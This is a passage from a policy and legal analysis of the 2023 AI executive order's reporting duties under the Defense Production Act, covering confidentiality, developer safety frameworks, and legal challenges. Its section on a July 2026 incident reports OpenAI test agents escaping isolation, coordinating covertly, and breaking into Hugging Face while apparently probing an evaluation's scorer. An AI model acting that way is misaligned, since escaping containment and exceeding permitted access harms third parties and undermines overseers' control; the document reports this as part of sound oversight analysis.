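The reporting duty probably did not apply to GPT-4o, since BIS thought a month later that the threshold was above virtually all models in use. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the results of any biological, cyber, tool-use and replication tests that it had left out of the card, and describe the changes it had made in response. Officials could also have asked follow-up questions, which readers of a system card can't do. But persuasion, the only category that OpenAI rated above low, was not among those four topics. The card also reports tests by two independent groups, METR (the successor to ARC Evals) and Apollo Research, and OpenAI could have argued that it had not "conducted" those.

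According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that the company no longer considered them useful evidence that it was below the next danger threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. No respondent thought that better tools could make the model able to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

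If the order had still been in force and the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic could have met the duty to report red-team results without mentioning the staff survey, because a survey is not a structured effort to find flaws in a system. It could also have left out its test scores on AI research, which is not one of the four topics. BIS would have had to ask how the company reached its conclusion, and then judge whether the opinions of a developer's own employees were good enough evidence. Section 4.2(a) did not require outsiders to examine the individual results or whether the evaluation methods work, though IAPS had recommended both in its review of Anthropic's first policy.

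## Who was told, and what had to follow

Disclosing a dangerous test result can mean reporting it confidentially to the government, publishing a summary (in a system card, for example), or notifying an outside evaluator who can examine the evidence. These forms of disclosure reach different readers and have different consequences. A duty to act on a danger is separate from a duty to disclose it, though people sometimes assume that a company that discloses a danger must then act on it. The order required the confidential report, but not the other forms of disclosure or any action on the danger.

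| | Report to government | Public summary | Outside evaluators | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, October 2023 | Required, confidential | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | None | Test results after release, where possible | Expert red-teaming before releasing an ASL-3 model | Pause until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Policy advice on the gravest chemical and biological threats | Risk Reports, with redactions | Aim of outside review | Keep up current safeguards; delay only in set situations |
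| OpenAI, December 2023 | Access to releases for testing | No firm promise | Independent audits of test scores | No release above medium risk, measured after safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No firm promise | Test results for major releases | Where OpenAI thinks them warranted | Safeguards before releasing a high-capability model |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Exploring alerts | No firm promise | Exploring | Pause or take other steps |
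| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Aim to share information about serious unmitigated risks | No firm promise | Optional | Internal approval of the safety case before release |

Most of these promises left the companies room for judgment. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would aim to inform government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company would decide whether its safeguards had dealt with the risk, and if it thought they had, the promise would not call for a report. The order required developers to report red-team results on the four interim topics even if they believed they had solved the problem.

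Anthropic has moved furthest toward publication. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing Risk Reports online that explain how its models' abilities, the likely threats and its safeguards fit together, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company will remove sensitive details, such as those about training methods and the organizations it works with. Since April 2026, the Long Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of these reports, and it can approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

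### What section 705(d) kept secret, and from whom

Section 705(d) of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) bars the release of companies' answers that the president deems confidential or for which a company requests confidential treatment, unless the president finds that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

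BIS applied the rule to its surveys in 15 CFR 702.3, a regulation it explained in the Federal Register (2015). BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, so a company need not request confidentiality. The president delegated the power to release answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who passed it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS. BIS defined "confidential" by reference to the DPA to distinguish it from "classified." The label therefore restricted what officials could release, but it did not make the answers subject to the clearance and storage rules for classified papers.

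The public had no right to the companies' answers, and neither the order nor the draft rule required BIS to publish even a summary. The Under Secretary could release an answer only on national defense grounds, not merely because the public would benefit from knowing it. The DPA defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space. An official who wanted to warn the public about a model would have had to justify the disclosure in those terms, most likely as a matter of homeland security. The company remained free to publish its own results, since section 705(d) protects the information that the government obtains from it.

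It is less clear whether Congress could have obtained the information, because section 705(d) makes no exception for it. Congress knew how to require information under the Act, since section 708 tells officials to send it copies of voluntary agreements among companies, along with annual reports. A committee could still have argued that giving papers to lawmakers for their official work does not count as disclosure under the statute. It could also have questioned the company directly.

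It was also unclear whether other agencies could see the results. Biden ordered companies to report to "the Federal Government", which suggests that he expected officials outside Commerce to see them. BIS normally conducts its studies at the request of other agencies and with their cooperation, but its regulation does not specify whether those agencies may read individual answers. The Energy Department had the most obvious use for biological test results, because it was building its own evaluations. If sharing within the executive branch counts as disclosure, the Under Secretary could have given that department the results only after finding that withholding them harmed the national defense.

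The rules gave BIS more freedom when it collected information. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't excuse a company from answering a survey, and BIS may survey nonprofits and universities as well as businesses. An outside evaluator who had promised a developer secrecy would still have had to answer BIS. Section 707 also protects people from liability for damages that result from complying with a rule under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

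The ban on disclosure is in the statute and in BIS's own regulation, so Trump did not lift it by revoking the order. In June 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained BIS's definition of confidential answers.

### A duty to answer and promises to act

To get an answer from a company that ignores a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena. The government can then ask a federal court to order the company to comply, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under section 706, the government can also ask a court to stop a violation of the DPA, but a company that reported an alarming result and released the model the next day would not have committed a violation.

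Section 4.2(a) did not require a company to fix a weakness, pause training or wait for approval. The company had to describe the measures it had taken "to meet safety objectives", but the order did not set any, so each company could measure its progress against its own objectives. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the reports would help the government decide whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities. Officials could also have decided not to use a model in weapons systems, which would have protected the military without keeping the model from anyone else.

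The frameworks contained the promises to act that the order lacked, but companies could change their own frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as covering both development and deployment. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". An unconditional promise would have mattered most once competition forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and keeping up, and the company withdrew it before then.

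Anthropic still promises to delay in the two situations described earlier, and it will publicly grade itself on its safety goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and it published the change with its reasons. Its openness answers the charge of secrecy but does little to help someone who had relied on the pause.

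An earlier episode shows how much a company controls when it enforces its own rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls:

- it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- it had replaced some of its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required;
- some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance;
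- the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months because rushed tests were worse. The company had written the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and then relaxed the rule, though it volunteered the facts and the longer interval may well have been sensible.

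The order's reporting duties lasted less than 15 months, while Anthropic's general promise to pause lasted 29. A final BIS rule would have been harder to remove than either, but it would still have contained no duty to pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments were adequate. The order let Commerce decide which developers had to report, but gave it no power to reject what they reported.

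### A model above its developer's own threshold

Suppose BIS had adopted its draft rule, and the developer in the example year had answered BIS's questions on 21 August. On 25 August, the developer's testers find that the model gives beginners substantial help with a pathogen, which puts the model above the danger threshold in the company's framework.

The company would have to tell BIS in its next set of answers, due on 21 November, 88 days after the finding. BIS would then know the result and the measures the company had taken. It could ask for clarification, but it could not make the company hold the model back. BIS would have no duty to act, and section 705(d) would prevent it from warning the public.

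The company's obligations would depend on its own framework. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, it would have to keep the model from users and secure the weights until the required protections were in place. Under OpenAI's first framework, it could release the model if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. Under Anthropic's current policy, it would have to maintain its existing level of protection against this kind of misuse, with no automatic pause. The company would decide what to tell the public and when.

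Suppose the company raises its threshold on 1 November, so that the August result falls below it. The answers due on 21 November must still include the result, but the company can truthfully describe the model as within its current limits. An official who had kept the old framework would notice the change. The public could see that the threshold had moved, but would not know that a model had already crossed the old one, because only BIS and the company would have the test result.

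### A developer with no framework

A second developer might train a model with the same ability but have no framework and have run no biological tests. Something close to this probably happened in the order's last weeks. Grok-3 had very probably crossed the reporting threshold by then, and its developer, xAI, did not publish a draft framework until February 2025.

BIS would know about the training run and the protection of the weights, and it could learn that the company had no biological results. The company would only have to answer BIS's questions. The public would know even less than in the first case, since the company would have published no promise to judge it by. The order would have added more in this case than in the first, because without it officials would have had to rely on whatever the company chose to reveal.

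BIS also had a stronger power that it did not include in the draft rule. Under section 705(a), the government can inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. If employees had noticed the model giving dangerous answers in ordinary use, officials could have questioned them under oath, even though the company had no formal test to report. But officials could have obtained only what someone already knew or had recorded, so they could not have used this power to get the missing evaluation.

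### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had no reporting duty under the 2023 order, which Trump had revoked 18 months earlier. By then, a new order relied on voluntary oversight without licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The intrusion is still a useful test of the broadest duty that BIS had proposed, although the proposal lapsed without becoming law.

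BIS added a fourth duty to the order's three subjects, a catch-all for "other information" on safety, reliability and national security. In the explanatory part of its notice, BIS listed this duty among those that section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates", but a few lines later it referred only to "obligations 1–3".

If the model met the definition, the intrusion easily fits the wording about safety and reliability. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Whatever their motive, a developer has a safety problem if its test agents can escape isolation and reach another company's systems. The national security wording probably applies too, because the same failure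 could have exposed a more sensitive target.

Without the additional duty, OpenAI might have been able to leave the intrusion out of its report. The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests on software vulnerabilities and exploits. A company could have reported how many exercises its agents solved and left out a break-in at another company by treating it as an accident outside the test.

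Even with the additional duty, OpenAI would not have had to volunteer the information, because the draft required BIS to send questions on a list of subjects. The timeline below assumes that OpenAI had a training run or cluster to report that quarter and that BIS took a week to send its questions. The dates of the actual events come from OpenAI's technical report and accounts in Fortune and Axios.

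| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the draft rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 15 July | | Quarterly notice of runs and clusters |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Nothing |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | Nothing |
| 22 July | | BIS sends its questions |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Nothing |
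| 21 August | | OpenAI's answers are due |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | Nothing |

On this schedule, BIS would have received OpenAI's account 32 days after the company made its finding and five days before the detailed reports came out. If BIS had not asked about incidents in July, the next answers would have been due on 21 November, 124 days after the finding. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within a day of discovering them would have produced a report on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the attack.

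Hugging Face had the most urgent need to know who had entered its systems, but the confidentiality rule would have barred BIS from passing on OpenAI's answer unless the Under Secretary found that withholding it harmed the national defense. OpenAI could have told Hugging Face directly, but the draft rule would not have required it to.

The public account came from the victim's announcement, OpenAI's own investigation and the work of two outside groups. METR's figures for the number of agents involved came from an investigation that neither the order nor the draft rule would have required. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios. OpenAI chose to pause some training, and Axios reported that the company would also rewrite its safety rules.

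This is a fairly good record for voluntary disclosure, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If the agents had broken into a company that noticed nothing or kept quiet, OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to publish. A question from BIS might then have been the only way for officials to learn of the attack.

### Secrecy and outside checking

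Supporters of confidential reporting argue that companies are more candid when they know their answers will stay private. This is plausible, since a developer that expects publicity has a reason to play down a bad result. But section 705(d) restricts only publication and disclosure, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still have used an answer to a company's disadvantage. In mandatory surveys of another industry, BIS assures companies that individual responses will not affect their eligibility for government funding. It gave no such assurance in its AI notice, and it planned to use the answers to judge which models were secure enough for defense products. A developer that hoped to supply the military would therefore have had a commercial reason to describe its security in flattering terms. The criminal penalty applies to willful failures, and a flattering description is hard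 to prosecute.

Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold training methods and plans for new computing clusters than to withhold test results. Companies would reasonably resist publishing methods and plans that are valuable to competitors, but a test result usually reveals little about how a developer built the model. Anthropic's plan to publish Risk Reports with redactions suggests that a company can separate sensitive information from test results, though the company decides what to redact. An outside reviewer with the full text could check whether the company had removed only what it needed to.

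The best reason to keep details private is security. A full description of how a company guards its weights would help an attacker, as would a dangerous prompt quoted in a red-team report. Knowing only that a model has crossed a danger threshold would help much less, although it might show which model is worth stealing.

The main argument for publication is that outsiders can find mistakes that the company and the government have missed. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out that it was ambiguous on a central point, the speed of AI progress that would count as dangerous. This could mean how fast AI abilities improve or how productive researchers become. Anthropic clarified the text 37 days later. BIS officials reading a confidential document could have raised the same point, but they might not have noticed it.

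Readers of a public document can check its wording and logic, but usually not the evidence behind it. For example, they could not have used a press release to count the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Officials with the power to demand records could have tested a company's claims more thoroughly, though section 705(d) would have barred them from showing the public what they found. Companies may also be tempted to write public reports for the press, and a company that honestly describes its failures may suffer more than one that publishes nothing.

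Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify when it hides that a model has crossed its developer's own threshold, because outsiders would need to know this to judge whether the company was keeping its promises. Section 705 lets the government obtain reports for itself but does not clearly let it make a company publish them. BIS could have asked developers to announce such results voluntarily, or the Under Secretary could have released them after finding that secrecy harmed the national defense.

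## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the duties

No court ruled on whether section 705 of the DPA covered the order's reporting duties. Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished its rule, and no company publicly challenged the January 2024 survey. The arguments therefore rest on the wording of the statute, how earlier presidents used it, and court decisions about other laws.

### The government's case

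BIS set out its reasoning in the explanatory part of its September 2024 notice. The argument has four steps:

1. Section 705 lets the government collect information for studies of the defense industrial base, meaning the companies that can supply what the military needs.
2. Advanced AI models are becoming part of that base.
3. The government must therefore know whether the models are available, reliable and secure, and whether they would be dangerous in hostile hands.
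4. It may therefore ask developers for their training plans, security measures and test results.

Biden had given a shorter version in the opening of section 4.2(a), where he wrote that the reports would ensure a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure".

### What section 705 covers

Section 705(a) lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act or to study how well industry can support the national defense. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) accepted that this language is broad and would give the president significant discretion over AI reporting.

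Mehra objects that the discretion extends only as far as the Act's purpose, which is to make critical goods and services available for the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. According to Mehra, Biden instead used the Act against general social harms such as fraud, discrimination and job losses.

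The passages Mehra quotes in support come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, which apply to all its subjects. Section 4.2 is narrower. None of its reports concerns fraud, bias or jobs, and the order defines the covered models by the serious risk they pose to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The DPA describes critical infrastructure in almost the same words, as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. The phrase also appears in other federal laws, so the drafters may not have taken it from the DPA, but the similarity still brings the covered models much closer to the Act's subject than Mehra allows. The compute threshold fits the Act less closely, because read literally it also required reports on large models with no dangerous ability.

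### AI developers and the defense industrial base

BIS's 2024 statement that AI models were becoming part of the defense industrial base was partly a prediction, and it has held up for the largest developers. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) described a Pentagon contract with Anthropic and wrote that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work. A developer that sells nothing to the military is a harder case. But section 705 applies to "any person", and a study of what industry could supply would be incomplete if it left out companies that were not yet suppliers.

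Mehra also argued that the DPA deals with shortages, whereas AI is not in short supply. The AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order. However, the shortage requirement applies to Title I of the Act, not to Section 705. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use Title I only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Such a requirement would be odd for Section 705, which is a power to study industry, because officials often ask questions to learn whether a shortage is coming.

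The historical part of Mehra's case has a similar weakness, because in each example a president was directing or paying for production. Eisenhower used the Act to expand mining for the national stockpile, Ford to streamline construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump directed companies to make ventilators. The industrial surveys that BIS has long run under section 705 are a better comparison for the reporting duties, but Mehra does not discuss them.

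Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense several times. In 1950, it covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. It has never added AI by name, but it would not have needed to if reports about AI fit the existing categories.

### Danger in hostile hands

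The information BIS wanted on training plans, reliability tests and security measures fits the statute easily because it bears on what the industry can supply. A defense contractor that builds a product around a commercial model needs that model to remain available, work reliably and be free from tampering. Requiring companies to report tests of whether a beginner could use a model to make a pathogen is harder to justify, because those tests concern the harm a product could do to the public. Section 705 refers to studies of industry's ability "to support the national defense", and a model that would be dangerous in a terrorist's hands can still serve the military very well.

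The government could have answered that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. That would help, but the study would still have to concern what industry can contribute. The other purpose in section 705, administering the Act, seems a better basis. BIS wrote that the reports would help the government decide whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities, and Title III allows the government to pay for expanding production that the national defense needs. If officials need test results to decide how to spend that money, collecting the results is part of administering the Act. This argument is weaker because almost any information could influence spending, and a court might have asked whether anyone in government was actually considering such spending.

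Mehra's own recommendations narrow the disagreement. Mehra would let the president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and thought it reasonable to expect courts to defer to such an order. Mehra also considers it lawful to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses, which goes further than Biden's order, since that required no tests. Mehra would require a concrete link to defense, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. BIS's notice came closer to meeting these conditions than the order had, because BIS wrote about theft and misuse by foreign adversaries and about the government's reliance on models in defense products.

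Mehra relied on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* for the required link. In that case, a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton had issued under a procurement statute. The judges looked for a clear "nexus" between the order and the statute's purposes, but they struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labor law. No federal law protected AI developers from having to report their tests. The case supports Mehra's demand for a connection but is weak evidence that Biden's order lacked one.

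### A survey or a regulation

Critics also objected that the government had presented a safety regime as a survey, and Buchanan's talk of a bar that companies had to meet gave the objection some support. The government's best reply to the claim that it was regulating AI development is that the order set no limit on training or release. But that doesn't settle whether a power to study industry allows a permanent duty to report.

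BIS's ordinary surveys are quite different from the AI rule. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out which costs and delays hold back industrial 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. The AI rule would have required a handful of companies to report every quarter on their plans, the dangers in their products and their capacity to supply them. That resembles the way a regulator monitors a small group of firms.

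The text of section 705 still supports BIS on this point. It lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and the power to require records would make little sense if the government could send only one questionnaire. The section sets no maximum frequency. A court that found quarterly reports too burdensome would have had to rely on the words "necessary or appropriate", which leave the choice largely to the president.

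One limit in Section 705 would have caused BIS trouble. The government may use the power only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and after making sure that other agencies don't have adequate data. Training, weights and red-team results are defined subjects, but the draft's catch-all heading on national security hardly defines anything, so the industry's complaint about scope had a legal basis as well as a practical one. BIS could have dealt with it by listing the additional subjects, such as serious security incidents, while keeping the quarterly schedule.

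### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance, on the reasoning that Congress is unlikely to grant such a power in vague or general words. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court wrote that judges should hesitate when the history and breadth of a claimed power, or its economic and political significance, make the claim extraordinary.

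Mehra argued that Biden's order might qualify. Developers would need specialist staff and new systems to prepare their disclosures, and the work might delay their products, though Mehra had no dollar figures. As evidence of political significance, Mehra noted that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and that 80 became law.

The economic part of the major questions argument is weak. Even at ten times BIS's estimate of the hours, a year of reporting would have cost roughly 1% as much as the computation for one training run at the threshold. The Supreme Court has since used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, as Rozenshtein noted, but those taxed imports throughout the economy, while the reporting duty required paperwork from a handful of very large firms. The political part is stronger, because AI regulation was and is contested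 and Congress had passed little on it. But the state bills proposed many different things, and legislators' general interest in AI doesn't make every federal questionnaire about it a major question.

The tariff decision weakens one possible defense of the order, that the doctrine does not apply to a president's own actions. In January 2025, Mehra noted that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations and suggested only that they might extend it to executive orders. Trump imposed the tariffs himself, by executive order, so a president can no longer count on being exempt. But Mehra also thought the doctrine was weaker where the president has constitutional powers of his own, as in foreign affairs. That would help a reporting duty more if the government justified it by the threat of foreign theft than by the safety of consumers.

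The doctrine would probably not have defeated the duties as Biden wrote them. It would have been a much greater obstacle if Commerce had later used the reports to decide which models companies could release, because section 705 contains nothing like a licensing power.

Some of those who say that so large a step needs Congress want Congress to take it, but Mehra preferred a narrower executive order under the same Act. Mehra doubted that Congress would pass restrictive AI laws and feared that a new regulatory agency would come under the influence of the largest companies.

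### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts accept many compulsory reports, such as tax returns and companies' financial statements, and are generally more tolerant of requirements to disclose facts than of requirements to express opinions. The objection to the AI reports would be that they made a developer write an unfavorable assessment of its own product for the government's use.

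This objection became more serious in August 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The judges thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions about potentially harmful material. California argued that the reports were confidential, but the judges decided that the First Amendment still applied. An AI developer could have made the same First Amendment argument against BIS, and BIS's promise of confidentiality would not have fully answered it.

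Most of the order's demands are still easier to defend than the California reports. The size of a training run, the names of those who hold the weights and the scores from completed tests are facts that a company already has, and reporting them requires no view about which lawful material is harmful. The objection has more force against questions that require judgment, such as the draft's request for information about national security "concerns" and the question of whether a company would pause development, which SIIA's letter suggests was in the survey.

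### Refusing to answer

Section 705 penalizes only willful failures to comply, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If BIS had instead asked a court to enforce a subpoena, a company could have argued that the demand was unlawful before a judge held the company in contempt.

Rozenshtein, drawing on the lawyer Charlie Bullock, thought a company facing a DPA order would probably comply under protest, because refusing risks prosecution, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. This works less well for a demand for information than for an order to supply goods, because a court can stop deliveries partway through but can't undo the disclosure of a developer's training plans. A developer that wanted to protect its secrets would have needed to sue before its answers were due, and BIS's draft allowed 30 days to respond.

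No company is publicly known to have refused to answer the January 2024 survey or to have sued over it. The White House's October 2024 account of the answers is consistent with this, though it didn't specify that every recipient had answered every question. The lack of a lawsuit is poor evidence that companies thought the survey was lawful. Several of the likely recipients had already promised the White House in July 2023 to share information about AI risks with governments, and answering confidentially was easier than a public dispute with an agency that controls exports of advanced technology. The companies had little reason to sue over the proposed quarterly rule, since courts normally review only final rules.

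### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those restrictions, but in January Hegseth had directed that all its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

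The next day, Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act, which lets the government direct companies' production and sales.

| | Biden's reporting duties | Hegseth's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the Act | Title VII, section 705 | Probably Title I |
| What the company must do | Answer questions about its models | Supply a model on the Pentagon's terms |
| Effect on the product | None | New terms of use, or a retrained model |
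| Finding the president must make first | None | That the material is scarce and essential |
| Main legal doubt | Whether tests for public dangers count as a study of industry | Whether the government can demand a product the company does not sell |

Nobody disputes that Title I lets the government put its own orders first, but it also allows the president to make companies accept contracts and to allocate goods and services on conditions he chooses. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

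The strength of Hegseth's position depended on what he demanded. If he wanted the same Claude model without the contract restrictions, he could argue that he was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version, though Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government on this point. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, he would be asking for something closer to a new product. Rozenshtein compared this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a judge in New York rejected. But the FBI relied on a statute that did not include a power to compel production, so Hegseth would have had a firmer basis. Retraining would also raise the First Amendment question of whether a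 developer's choices in training a model are protected expression. Biden's reporting duties did not raise this question because they left those choices to the developer.

Biden's use of the Act helps the Pentagon because, as Rozenshtein observed, it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. But it is only evidence of how one administration read the statute, and a company that answers a questionnaire does not accept that the government had the right to send it. It also has no bearing on the main dispute under Title I, because a questionnaire does not require a company to supply anything.

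The inference works better in the other direction, from Title I to section 705. If the government can place compulsory orders for AI under Title I, officials need to know what AI developers can provide, and section 705 lets them collect the information they need to administer the Act. An official who defends Hegseth's threat therefore can't easily argue that section 705 excludes AI developers. Rozenshtein pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's milder reporting duties "overreach".

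Rozenshtein also noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of the survey, because companies had to decide whether to answer it long before any court could have ruled on whether they were obliged to.

### Expiry and renewal

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has extended it many times. Earlier renewals kept it in force until 30 September 2026. The sunset clause exempts a few provisions, including the protection from liability in section 707. It doesn't exempt section 705, which gives the government its power to demand reports from industry, so that power would expire with the other temporary provisions.

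The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 on 15 April 2026 to report a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. The bill would extend the Act until 30 September 2031. It would also limit the Title I priority power to public health emergencies and to national emergencies and natural disasters declared by the president. A defense secretary could no longer rely on the president's general judgment that an order would promote the national defense, though the president could still declare an emergency for the purpose. None of the main changes that the Congressional Research Service listed would narrow the government's power to question companies. The bill's new powers to collect information mainly concern how federal agencies plan to use the Act. Nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by 13 August.

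Congress chose a short extension instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from early August, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the resulting law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) gives the signing date as 3 September and lists defense production among the authorities the law extended.

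The administration has kept using the Act since the old expiry date. On 22 October, Trump determined that oil production and refining were essential to the national defense, which made federal funding under the Act possible, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported a plan to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. Most Americans do not think of ordinary fuel as a defense product, and critics of Biden's order who want a strict reading of the Act could object to these measures too.

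At the start of December, the DPA was days from its next expiry date. The White House budget office had asked Congress for another stopgap funding law lasting until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The September extension of the DPA was part of a stopgap law, so the next one may also extend the Act. If Congress passes it without an extension, a president could not use section 705 to require new reports from AI developers until Congress revived it. When the Act lapsed in September 1990, President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to reproduce some of its provisions during the Gulf War.

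## The January 2025 revocation and what is reported since

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

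### What ended and what remained

The revocation changed officials' duties more than companies' duties. The Secretary of Commerce was no longer instructed to require reports under section 4.2(a) or to keep the thresholds up to date. Companies already had no continuing duty to report, because BIS had sent them only one survey and the quarterly notices were still only a draft requirement.

The rule was only a proposal, so it did not need to be repealed. An agency can withdraw a proposal by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, but leaving it alone has the same effect on companies. Neither of Trump's January orders names the rule, but the second covered it indirectly. In that order, Trump told three of his advisers to identify actions under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. A plan for compulsory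 reports was an obvious candidate. If a later administration wanted to revive it, BIS would probably have to invite comments again, because the facts in its notice date from 2024.

Neither order mentions the companies' answers to the 2024 survey, so neither required BIS to publish, return or destroy them. The ban on disclosure in section 705(d) still applies to them. They have probably lost much of their value, because companies have since released or abandoned the models they were planning to train in early 2024.

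Commerce's power to survey industry also survived, because it comes from the DPA and both January orders leave intact any authority a statute grants to an agency. BIS was therefore free to send developers the same questionnaire again. It still uses this power in other industries, including for a November 2026 survey of 3D printing. That survey was issued under section 705, according to Newsroom America, and the Pentagon plans to use the answers in its purchasing policies and investments.

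Biden's plan to collect reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies ended in a similar way. That part of the order relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Barack Obama declared in 2015. Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that the emergency "remains in effect", so the plan's legal basis was still in place after the plan ended.

### The reasons Trump gave

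Few of Trump's stated reasons apply to the reporting duties. In the first order, he called the previous administration's practices "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical" in a passage about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy. In the second, he wrote that existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not single out section 4.2 or argue that the DPA could not support it.

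The point about ideology is irrelevant to reports about training runs, weights and tests for weapons. The point about barriers applies to these reports, but they would have cost very little compared with training a model, and BIS could have narrowed its open-ended questions without ending the scheme.

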